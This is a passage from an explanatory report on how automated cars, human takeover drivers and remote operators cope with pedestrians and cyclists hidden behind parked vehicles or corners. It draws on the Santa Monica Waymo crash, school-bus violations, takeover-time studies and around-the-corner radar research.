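In this crash, reacting a third of a second sooner had about the same effect as approaching 3 mph slower. A human with the slower response who approached at 14 mph would have hit the girl at about 6 mph, as the taxi did. At 13 mph, that driver would not have hit her, and at the speed limit of 25 mph, the driver would have hit her before starting to brake. Whether a human would have done better therefore depends mostly on how fast that person would have passed the queue.

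At a lower speed, the taxi might also have missed the girl without having to stop, a possibility the table leaves out. She had almost cleared the front of the taxi, and a slower one would have reached her path a moment later.

Concluding that 15 mph is the right speed for such a street would be hindsight, because a child could appear closer next time. If one appeared 3 metres ahead, a car with the quicker response could stop in time only from about 8 mph (14 km/h) or less. A better argument for 15 mph is that it had been the limit until 12 metres before the crash, and the queue of cars with children getting out continued past the sign that ended the zone.

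With the assumed values, the taxi was only about 4.5 metres past the end of the zone when the girl appeared. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with ordinary acceleration, so its speed does not prove that it broke the lower limit. But if it obeyed that limit, it was speeding up beside the queue, which is hard to call cautious.

In the taxi's favour, it was driving 8 mph below the posted limit. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. He also said the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

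Both investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Neither agency appears to have announced a result by early December 2026.

### Earlier collisions at junctions

Waymo had reported collisions involving blocked views before. Nyberg and colleagues list three from its reports to NHTSA:

- In October 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco collided with a passenger car that a city bus had hidden at a junction.
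- In February 2024, also at a San Francisco junction, a Waymo car hit a cyclist whom a delivery truck had hidden.
- In April 2024, in Phoenix, an SUV that had stopped in the next lane hid a car turning left across the Waymo car's path.

The injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame. Nyberg and colleagues note that the human drivers involved did not avoid the collisions either, and infer that the situations were difficult for both sides. This is weak evidence about how a human would have done in the Waymo car's place, because the other road users approached from a different direction and at a different speed, and the bus or truck probably blocked their view too. A comparison like the one for Santa Monica would require each car's approach speed and the distance at which the other road user came into view.

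Test drivers sometimes take over before anything happens. Companies that test automated cars in California have to report these disengagements, when the system is switched off or the human driver takes control. Apple's report for 2023 lists 11 in which something blocked the sensors' view and the safety driver had to step in. Blocked views therefore also cause trouble in routine testing, but we can't tell from these cases how many of the 11 would have ended in a crash.

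Injury counts can also be misleading. KQED reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. It also describes a case in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. That injury did not involve a hidden road user, so a total that included it would be a poor measure of the danger at blind corners.

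### Stopped school buses

A stopped school bus hides children much as a parked van does, but every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A car therefore only has to recognise the bus and its signals and then stop, without estimating whether a child is behind the bus.

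By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. In one Austin case, a car drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but the Austin district said the violations continued.

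The NTSB opened a separate investigation into these cases on the day of the Santa Monica crash. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which usually examines whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the Austin cases had led to a collision and that the company's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. Riggs, who had looked into the cases, told KQED that the Waymo cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. Human drivers break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year, according to an association of state school transport directors. But 23 and 42 million are counts, not rates, and comparing them fairly would require the number of school buses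 that Waymo's cars met in Austin and the number that human drivers met. Peña gave only a nationwide figure for Waymo, of thousands a week.

Even if the cars do better than people on average, these cases are a reason for caution about using rules to handle hidden space. The rule here is simple and the bus is large and brightly coloured, yet a software update did not fully solve the problem. A rule would probably be harder to apply to a gap in a queue of cars where a child is about to step out, because nothing marks the gap.

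### How people drive when they cannot see

Drivers slow down when they can see less. In an early experiment by Senders and colleagues, people drove wearing a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. When the experimenters controlled the visor, drivers went slower if it stayed closed for longer. When the drivers controlled it, they kept it closed for less time at higher speeds. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe this work and attribute the pattern to drivers trying to limit their uncertainty, which builds up while they cannot see.

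When a visor blocks someone's whole view, they know they cannot see, but a driver passing a parked van can see a long stretch of empty road and may not think about the gap beside the van. This may explain why people do not behave the same way at every hidden space. In Narksri's study, drivers fell into three speed patterns at blind junctions, and even prudent drivers rarely slow to a crawl beside parked cars.

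Engström and colleagues built a model that produces both kinds of behaviour. A simulated driver approaches a stopped bus at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind it. The driver estimates how likely this is, and prefers to drive near the speed limit, brake gently and avoid a conflict. Five times a second, the model simulates many possible sequences of actions over the next 4 seconds and scores each one. A sequence scores well if it leads to what the driver prefers or provides useful information. The model carries out the first step of a high-scoring sequence, then starts again. This approach, called active inference, comes from neuroscience.

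They ran the model in three versions:

- With a 20% belief that a pedestrian was there, the driver slowed down, reached the point where the space behind the bus came into view, and sped up again.
- With a belief of 0%, the driver passed the bus at close to the speed limit.
- With a 20% belief and room to move sideways, the driver also moved left, saw behind the bus about a second sooner and lost less speed.

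The second driver planned as well as the first and had the same preferences. It differed only in its belief, which was wrong because the true chance in the simulation was still 20%. Engström and colleagues compare this driver to a novice who has not yet learned where pedestrians appear, or to someone who is drunk and overconfident. On this account, a driver can pass a school too fast simply because nobody has ever run out in front of them.

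The model illustrates a mechanism and does not measure how people drive. Engström and colleagues set the preferences by hand and assumed that a pedestrian who is present always steps out. Drivers pass a great many stopped buses for every pedestrian who steps out, so 20% is far too high for an ordinary street, and a realistic figure might produce much less slowing. Three of the six authors worked for Waymo.

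A successor to NIEON, which Waymo calls ReD (for "reference driver"), could address NHTSA's question more directly. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published it in June with researchers at Delft University of Technology, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Waymo (2026) says that, unlike models of last-second reactions, ReD can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

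Someone could in principle place ReD on 24th Street several seconds before the girl appeared and see how fast it drove beside the queue. Waymo's announcement does not mention such a test. The result would depend heavily on the model's assumed probability that a child would run out, which the tester would have to choose. At 20%, the model would probably slow well below 17 mph, and at zero it might drive at the speed limit.

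The choice matters more because Waymo helped build the model. Four of its seven authors were Waymo employees, and Waymo paid for part of the Delft research, according to the competing-interests statement in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can run the test with other values.

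A roadside camera would avoid this problem by recording how fast human drivers pass the queue on 24th Street at drop-off time. The taxi was less cautious than most drivers if they pass at 12 mph, and more cautious if they pass at 25 mph. But matching the typical driver would not show that the taxi was careful enough, because the typical driver may never have seen a child run out.

### Why a list of crashes is not a crash rate

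A single crash can show what went wrong and how fast the car was going, but comparing how often automated cars and human drivers hit hidden pedestrians also requires exposure data, meaning how much each group drove and in what conditions. In the United States, companies must report crashes that involve automated driving, but most do not disclose their mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its mileage voluntarily.

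IIHS used Waymo's mileage to estimate a crash rate. It first discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. To make the comparison with human drivers fairer, it then kept only incidents that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, since Waymo must also report minor bumps that a human driver might never mention. Over roughly 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

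Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that, in Waymo's own research covering more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers. This is the figure most relevant to hidden pedestrians, and such a large difference would be hard to achieve if the cars did badly whenever someone stepped out from behind a vehicle. But the figure also includes pedestrians in plain view, whom a car that is never drunk or distracted should easily avoid. The total could therefore look excellent even if the cars were no better than people at avoiding hidden pedestrians.

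Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring collisions with hidden road users. A mile of open boulevard may contain no hidden spaces, while a few hundred metres beside a school at 8:30 may contain dozens. A useful rate would divide collisions by the number of hidden spaces the cars passed, separately for each speed range, and would include human drivers passing the same kinds of spaces.

Even with that count, a few crashes would not give a precise rate. If a fleet passed a million such gaps and hit one person, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 40 million to more than five in a million. Near misses would give more information because they are far more common than collisions. Waymo's cars already record the positions of nearby vehicles and the people who emerge from behind them, so the company could count both the gaps and the near misses in its own data.

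## Can a human driver take over in time?

The taxi in Santa Monica had no driver. Most cars that can steer and brake by themselves do have one, and a carmaker might hope to leave blind corners to that person. This works only if the driver can take over in the time available at the corner.

*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires a Level 3 system to give the driver at least 10 seconds to resume control. At 30 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 10 seconds. On the narrow street with the house at the corner, the cyclist came into view 3.5 metres from the bumper, 0.43 seconds before the collision. On the one-lane street, an obstacle round the bend appeared only 22 metres ahead, or 2.6 seconds away at 30 km/h.

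A takeover request that comes when the hazard appears is therefore too late. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can give its driver 10 seconds only if it is moving at 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), which is slower than walking pace. A car that brakes by itself, with a response time of 1 second, can be travelling at 24 km/h and still stop before reaching the pedestrian.

The system could instead send a request before every blind corner on its map. That would give the driver enough time, but in an old town with a junction every 100 metres, the car reaches the next corner 12 seconds after the last one. The driver would put down the phone, steer past the corner, hand back control and hear the next request about 2 seconds later. They would have to stay ready for the whole trip and would gain little from the automation. The map would also leave out parked vans. If the sensors detect a van 50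 metres ahead, the driver has 6 seconds to take over.

Almost all of these requests would concern an empty side street. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and warn that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the system can no longer cope, which in most experiments is when the car would hit something. Liang and colleagues call the time left after the takeover the buffer. The driver needs it to brake or steer round the hazard.

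The review cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover measurements from earlier studies. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers are near the lower end of that range, but a few take far longer, so allowing only the average time leaves some drivers without enough.

When a driver has to take over, the response time in the stopping formula rises from the car's 1 second to 2.72 seconds. With 10 metres to the collision point and braking of 6.5 m/s², this lowers the highest safe speed from 24 to 12 km/h. With 20 metres, it falls from 39 to about 22 km/h. Even the lower speeds are optimistic, because the calculation assumes an average driver and brakes that act as soon as the pedal is touched.

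Drivers respond faster when they have less time. In one experiment in the review, their mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. But hurried drivers tend to overreact, and they drive worse afterwards.

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments on time budgets, with reported speeds from 60 to 130 km/h. The researchers tested budgets between 2 and 60 seconds and recommended between 5 and 15. On average, the recommended budget allowed about 2.7 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds for the buffer. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 72 metres in that combined time. Nine of the experiments compared several budgets, and in six of those the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried. The best budget may therefore be longer than the recommended ones.

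In a driving simulator study with 27 people, the automation switched off 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a road hazard. Few of the drivers with 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, but most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did. Of the three times, 2 seconds is the closest to what a driver would have at a blind corner.

The Delft group behind the review also ran an experiment to find the best buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a test of 57 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. The drivers did a memory task on a screen until the car asked them to take over, 7 seconds before it would reach a crash ahead. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of task difficulty. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds went with the safest and most comfortable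 manoeuvres.

However, the budget in this experiment was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer that long. The result may partly reflect that quick drivers do well, or that people respond quickly in easy situations. The effect of traffic is clearer. With more vehicles around, the same drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. The group proposes that a car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a preferred buffer. For an average driver, that gives a budget of roughly 8 seconds.

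In *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), 37 people in a simulator took over with 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice on rural and city roads, all with a 70 km/h limit, and then drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds. The amount of notice made no significant difference to where they looked while driving or how steadily they held their speed. This does not show that 4 seconds is enough to avoid a pedestrian, because there was no danger ahead in any of the runs, and the car stopped if the driver ignored the request.

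### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

A driver can touch the wheel within a few seconds and still not know what is happening on the street. *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, from the German insurance industry's accident researchers (UDV), reports a simulator study with 60 people aged 20 to 76. After a very distracting task, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds.

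The same share of drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and the speedometer, up to 5 seconds longer than people who had driven by hand throughout took in the same situation. UDV treats these glances as signs that the driver has begun to understand the traffic. Similar shares of both groups then had collisions or near misses, so the delay did not clearly lead to more crashes in this study.

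A driver's glance at the speedometer is weak evidence that they have anticipated hidden hazards. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Fisher and colleagues used a more direct measure. They tracked drivers' eye movements in a simulator to see whether they noticed latent hazards, which are places where something could go wrong although nothing has happened yet, such as a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing. People who drove by hand throughout detected nearly 40% more of these hazards than people who had taken over 4 seconds earlier. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to anticipate hazards as well as those who had driven throughout.

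This is probably the most relevant figure for blind corners, because a human can add the expectation that someone may come out. A driver who takes over 4 seconds before the corner can brake for a child in view but is less likely to slow down for one who may be hidden.

The effects can also last. Gomaa and colleagues compared drivers' gaze after a takeover with their gaze when they drove the whole route by hand. On rural roads, drivers directed 4.1% of their glances at the mirrors after a takeover and 7.7% in manual driving. In the city, the shares were 3.5% and 7.4%.

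The table converts these times into distances at 30 km/h.

| What has happened since the request | Time | Distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver has made a first control input (Liang and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 23 m |
| 90% have looked at the road (UDV) | 3–4 s | 25–33 m |
| 90% have hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals (UDV) | 6–7 s | 50–58 m |
| Drivers anticipate hazards as well as in manual driving (Samuel and colleagues) | 8 s | 67 m |
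| Minimum time under UN Regulation 157 has passed | 10 s | 83 m |
| 90% have glanced at the mirror and speedometer (UDV) | 12–15 s | 100–125 m |

The 10 seconds in the regulation are thus enough for most people to physically take over and, on average, to regain their ability to anticipate hazards. Some people need longer, and the 10 seconds are based on a driver who was awake and in the seat.

### Experiments closer to a street

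Most takeover experiments use motorways, where Level 3 systems operate. A few add city streets or pedestrians, with mixed results.

In a second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, 29 drivers had 7 seconds to avoid a crash scene, roadworks or a police operation that blocked the lane. When they responded, they took an average of 2.4 seconds in the city, where the average speed limit was 30 km/h, and 2.9 seconds on faster rural roads. They missed 18 of 232 takeover requests, about one in 13, and the car then stopped by itself. Fourteen of the missed requests came from the half of the drivers with shorter glances at the road, and most of those 14 had appeared only on a tablet beside the steering wheel.

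The 18 drivers in *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* showed the opposite pattern. In a simulated city, they responded more slowly, reported a higher workload and looked around less systematically than on a motorway. Summarising the news delayed them more than listening to music or watching a video. The two results are compatible if difficult scenes slow people down, since the city roads were the slower and easier ones in Gomaa and colleagues' study. Small samples could also explain the difference.

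*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 38 drivers received a spoken takeover request before one of two hazards. Either a pedestrian unexpectedly walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed car blocked the left lane. Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first control input to get clear of the pedestrian, and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crash. They also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian. Having a conversation or doing a memory task during the automated drive made little difference to either time.

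These figures measure how long the manoeuvre lasted, not how quickly drivers reacted. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because the pedestrian stayed in the road. The braking figures are more useful here. Drivers slowed at an average of 3.3 m/s² for the pedestrian, about half the 6.5 m/s² assumed in the stopping formula, although the average includes the gentler parts of each manoeuvre.

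None of these hazards was hidden behind an object. Studies of poor visibility mostly use fog, which is a different problem. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) had 30 drivers take over behind another car at 80 km/h, in clear weather and in fog with 140 metres of visibility (*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*). The fog did not significantly change how long the drivers took, but the car in front was never more than about 90 metres away, so they could see it in both conditions.

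The experiment closest to a blind-corner situation took place on a test track. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, hid a stationary balloon car behind a moving vehicle. After 30 minutes of driving, the vehicle swerved and revealed the balloon car about 3 seconds before impact. The participants were 48 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. In the automated runs, a driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car, while the participants believed it was driving itself.

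Seventeen people received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would have hit the balloon car, and 16 received one 18 seconds before. The other 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. Everyone avoided the balloon car. Those with 18 seconds' notice began to brake first, some before the balloon car came back into view.

The timing explains the result. An earlier test showed that drivers could need up to 6 seconds to switch off the automation, so Pipkorn and colleagues sent the later takeover request 6 seconds before the hazard appeared. When it appeared, the drivers already had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, as manual drivers would. In most earlier simulator studies, the request came at the same moment as the hazard. In one of these, drivers who had 5 or 7 seconds to respond left their lane, or braked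 and steered two to three times as hard as manual drivers.

This is good evidence that a request sent before the hidden space opens can work, but weaker evidence that it would work on a street. Three seconds is several times as long as a driver would have with the cyclist at the corner, and the balloon car stood still in the lane. The car was also briefly visible 11 seconds before impact, as the road passed over a crest, so people who had taken over early may have noticed it. Even with no crashes among 33 takeovers, the true crash rate could be as high as 9%.

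### Level 2: supervising without a request

A Level 2 system sends no takeover request before a blind corner, because the driver is already supposed to be watching. These systems are far more common than Level 3 systems. Carmakers sold 11.2 million vehicles with them in 2020, according to Hua and colleagues, and some now allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions.

Victor and colleagues used the same manoeuvre with the balloon car in 2018 to test this kind of supervision. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the drivers supervised a nearly perfect assistance system for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front swerved aside. No warning sounded. About a third of the drivers crashed, although they had as much time to see the balloon car as those in the later test. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, so they realised too late, or not at all, that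 they had to act themselves.

The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that seeing the hazard is only part of the supervisor's task. Drivers who get a takeover request know that they have to control the car, while a supervisor has to work out in the last seconds whether the car is about to brake. After 30 minutes of faultless automated driving, the supervisors in this test had learned to expect that it would.

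#### The case for attentive supervisors

Some evidence suggests that attentive drivers can take over in time. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. These were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. A driver who responds that quickly could stop for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead from up to 22 km/h, close to the 24 km/h for a car that responds in 1 second.

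*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, describes a study of eight professional driving assessors in real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a converted Renault, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road, while a hidden driver in front simulated a Level 3 system. They could have ignored the road, but they kept scanning the traffic, stayed physically ready and often took over before any request. The paper also cites on-road studies in which people responded faster than in simulators and became quicker over several rides.

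Assessors who train driving examiners are about as attentive as drivers get, and an experimenter sat beside them, reminding them to think aloud. The drives were also short. The drivers in Victor's test had half an hour to get used to a car that made no mistakes, whereas owners have months.

When a child steps out from a blind corner, even an alert supervisor responds no faster than the car's own emergency braking, unless the car fails to detect the child. Supervisors can therefore help mainly by slowing the car earlier, which means overriding the system while the space ahead looks empty and the car seems to be driving well.

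#### Drivers who override a passing manoeuvre

People sometimes override an automated system that is handling the situation. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, put 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a simulated Level 3 car on a residential street with a limit of 40 km/h. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane, so the automated car had to pass it on the side used by oncoming traffic. It either passed slowly or stopped and waited for a gap. The car could handle every situation, but the participants knew only that it would not issue a takeover request and that they could intervene.

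They took control in 57 of 276 passes, about one in five. The share depended strongly on the oncoming traffic:

- With no oncoming vehicle nearby, they intervened in 8 of 92 passes.
- With a steady stream of oncoming vehicles close by, they intervened in 15 of 92.
- With an oncoming vehicle far away, they intervened in 34 of 92.

Participants said they doubted whether the car could detect a distant vehicle. More than half of the interventions came while the car was approaching the stopped vehicle, but 32% came as it was moving into the opposite lane, where a sudden change of control could cause trouble.

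The experiment shows that drivers who keep watching will act on their own concerns, but these drivers were reacting to an oncoming car in plain view. None of the 12 scenarios had a pedestrian hidden behind the stopped vehicle, so the results do not show whether anyone would have slowed down for one.

#### What driver monitoring can add

The hand and gaze checks that UN rules require at Level 2 can catch a driver who is looking at a phone, but not one whose mind is wandering or who wrongly believes the car will brake. The drivers who crashed in Victor's test described having this mistaken belief.

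Liang and colleagues rate the driver's gaze as a strong predictor of slow responses, although bad lighting or a blocked camera can spoil the measurement. A Level 3 car could use gaze tracking to send takeover requests earlier to a distracted driver, but at a blind corner this helps only if the car can identify the corner in advance. A Level 2 car could instead drive more slowly whenever the driver looks away, which would help with every hidden space.

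### Level 3: where requests are allowed

UN Regulation 157 still allows Level 3 lane keeping only on motorway-like roads, away from ordinary street corners. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic fallback when the driver does not respond. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the regulation is in force in more than 50 countries that apply UN vehicle rules and now also covers heavy vehicles.

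Even on these roads, a takeover request cannot deal with a sudden hazard. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, but long-range radar reaches only 200 to 250 metres. If a stopped lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds at that speed. The car has to brake on its own and tell the driver afterwards. With a 1-second response and braking of 6.5 m/s², it can stop in 136 metres. A 10-second warning works for limits that the system can predict, such as a tunnel, roadworks or the end of the approved road.

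According to Hua and colleagues, three carmakers had put Level 3 systems on sale by 2025: Honda in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany in 2024. In the United States, where no federal rule covers such systems, the Mercedes-Benz system worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have since paused Level 3, citing low demand, expensive hardware and the few conditions in which it works. Some of them plan to bring it back or go straight to Level 4.

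The new UN regulation on automated driving, which is not yet in force, is meant to cover Level 3 and above, including on urban roads where cars mix with other road users. Manufacturers could then seek approval for Level 3 systems in town, within the limits of national law. Hua and colleagues conclude that 10 seconds is often enough for drivers to take over from an undemanding task, but that they may need longer in the city, when an obstacle appears suddenly or when the task is absorbing. They also describe drivers who fell asleep, left their seat or drove drunk while a system was on. A Level 3 system in town would therefore need to get past each blind corner without its driver's help, as a Level 4 system does.

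### Level 4: help from a distance

Driverless cars have no one on board to take over, but their operators employ remote staff. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) distinguish between staff who look after passengers and breakdowns, staff who manage a fleet and tell cars how to proceed, and staff who drive a car from a distance. Most of their examples belong to the first two groups. Zoox staff gave the company's robotaxis guidance in ambiguous situations while the cars kept driving themselves. Nissan planned for staff to draw a path round an obstacle on a screen for the car to follow. Staff for a shuttle in Texas authorised it to restart after it stopped for a person or an object.

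In all of these cases, the car has already stopped or slowed down before a person gets involved. To brake for a child who steps out a second before impact, remote staff would have to be watching that car at that moment. Companies want each person to look after several cars, since one person per car would cost too much. Mutzenich and colleagues mention the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which the test car's software did not decide that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle. A remote operator could hardly have received an alarm and braked in that time. The safety driver in the car did not prevent the crash either.

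Remote staff could be more useful when a car has stopped at a blind junction and its program keeps it from moving. From the camera images, an operator might judge that drivers on the other road can see the car's bumper and will give way, a judgment the program may be unable to make. But the images come from the car's own cameras, so a house that blocks the car's view also blocks the operator's. Unless another camera covers the side street, the operator cannot see a child behind the house any better than the car can. After the operator tells it to go, the car still has to edge forward slowly enough to stop by itself.

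## Can sensors on the car detect what is round the corner?

A car that cannot rely on a driver or a remote operator at a blind corner has to see more by itself. The cheapest way is to mount sensors where they reach the corner first. On the narrow street with the house, a sensor on the far front corner or an extra metre of lateral clearance lets the car detect the cyclist only 1.5 to 1.7 metres earlier, which is still too late to stop from 30 km/h.

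Sensor position matters more once the car has almost stopped. The car stuck at this junction had to see about 26 metres into the side street before its planning program would let it cross. A roof sensor sees that far only when it is 15 centimetres short of the corner, and by then the bumper is 1.85 metres into the side street, almost in the cyclist's path. A sensor on the far front corner of the car sees that far while the bumper is still 23 centimetres short of the side street. Side streets join from both sides, so the car needs a sensor on each front corner, as well as the roof sensor to look over parked cars.

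Without front sensors, the car has to edge forward. At 3 km/h it can stop within 0.9 metres, even with a response time of 1 second, and it takes 2.4 seconds to cover the extra 2 metres.

### Planning a path that opens the view

A planning program can also look for paths that let the car's sensors see more. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, by Zhang and Fisac of Princeton University, uses this approach in a game between the car and a hidden opponent, called the pursuer, which knows exactly where the car is.

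The game has two stages. At first the car cannot see the pursuer and has to commit to a path blindly. Once the pursuer comes into view, the car can answer each of their moves. Zhang and Fisac work backwards from the second stage and calculate two things for each moment of a planned path:

- the danger zone, meaning every state of the pursuer from which the car could no longer escape, whatever it did
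- the hidden set, meaning every state the pursuer could have reached by then without the car detecting them

The path is safe if the two never overlap. For example, a car approaching a junction at 30 km/h can still stop when it is 13.7 metres away, so it may drive up to that point without knowing whether the side road is empty, as long as enough of the side road will be in view by then.

The new program was tested in the CARLA simulator at a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. A program that avoided the whole reachable set always left the car stuck before the junction. With the new program, the car slowed down but kept going. In one run, a hidden vehicle came into view far enough away for the car to accelerate across ahead of it. In another, the vehicle appeared sooner, so the car stopped, waited, and then edged in. In a third scene, the car was 10 metres behind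 a slow truck on an undivided road, and it dropped back to see more of the oncoming lane before trying to overtake.

The simulated car could brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s², and the simulator gave it the exact position of every visible vehicle. It still avoided the full reachable sets of all but one hidden road user at a time. The method also depends on the car seeing round the corner early. On the narrow street, a roof sensor can see only about 0.3 metres up the cyclist's path when the car reaches its last safe stopping point, so the program would have to slow the car almost as much as a simpler program would.

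A Stanford planner gains some of the same benefit by steering. In *Occlusion-Aware MPC for Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation with Unseen Dynamic Obstacles*, Firoozi, Mir and colleagues make a robot keep a minimum distance from anywhere a hidden pedestrian could reach, and require every plan to end in a stop. The robot therefore swings wide before a corner, which gives it a better view, although the planner does not aim for one. The robot leaves more room if the pedestrian is assumed to move faster.

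The simulated track was 1 metre wide, the robot had a radius of 20 centimetres, and the hidden pedestrian moved at 0.5 m/s, about a third of a brisk walking pace. In tests, a small wheeled robot also took wide turns. A car 2 metres wide on a street with oncoming traffic has much less room to turn wide.

### What an earlier warning is worth

Even with better placement and steering, the car's ordinary sensors need a direct line of sight to detect someone. Non-line-of-sight sensing uses reflected radio waves, light or sound to detect people sooner. Each extra second of warning lets a car at 30 km/h begin braking 8.3 metres earlier. The table applies the stopping formula to the cyclist on the narrow street, whom the roof sensor detects 0.43 seconds before the collision. It uses a response time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s².

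| Extra warning | Impact speed when approaching at 30 km/h | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 30 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 1 s | 17 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 1.5 s | stops in time | 41 km/h |

At 30 km/h, up to 0.57 seconds of extra warning doesn't help, because the car still reaches the cyclist before its brakes act. A short warning helps only if the car has already slowed down. The figures assume that the car gives the warning the same weight as a direct sighting and immediately brakes fully.

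### Radar reflected off walls and parked cars

Car radar works at about 77 GHz, with waves roughly 4 millimetres long. Many walls are smooth on that scale, so they reflect the waves much as a mirror reflects light. A pulse can bounce off a wall, hit a hidden cyclist and return by the same route. The radar then shows the cyclist at the mirror-image position behind the wall. If the wall's location is known, software can calculate the true position.

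In *Seeing Around Street Corners*, Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019) used radar in the front bumper of a Mercedes-Benz test car to detect moving objects round corners. A lidar sensor first finds straight stretches of wall at least 1 metre long. If a moving object appears to be behind one of them, the software treats the radar echo as a reflection off the wall and calculates where the object really is. A neural network then tracks the object across measurements. The software concentrates on moving objects because echoes from stationary objects would drown out the faint reflections.

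The researchers recorded 100 sequences with hidden pedestrians and cyclists, using house walls, parked cars, a guard rail and a kerbstone as reflectors. On four scenes that the network had not been trained on, the estimated positions were about 0.1 metres off on average. Detecting people was harder than locating them. Average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as more people are found and falls with false detections, was 68 for pedestrians and 62 for cyclists, even when a rough overlap with the true position was enough. On a tracking score where 1 is perfect and every miss, false detection and mix-up lowers the result, the system reached 0.58 for hidden road users and 0.85 for visible ones.

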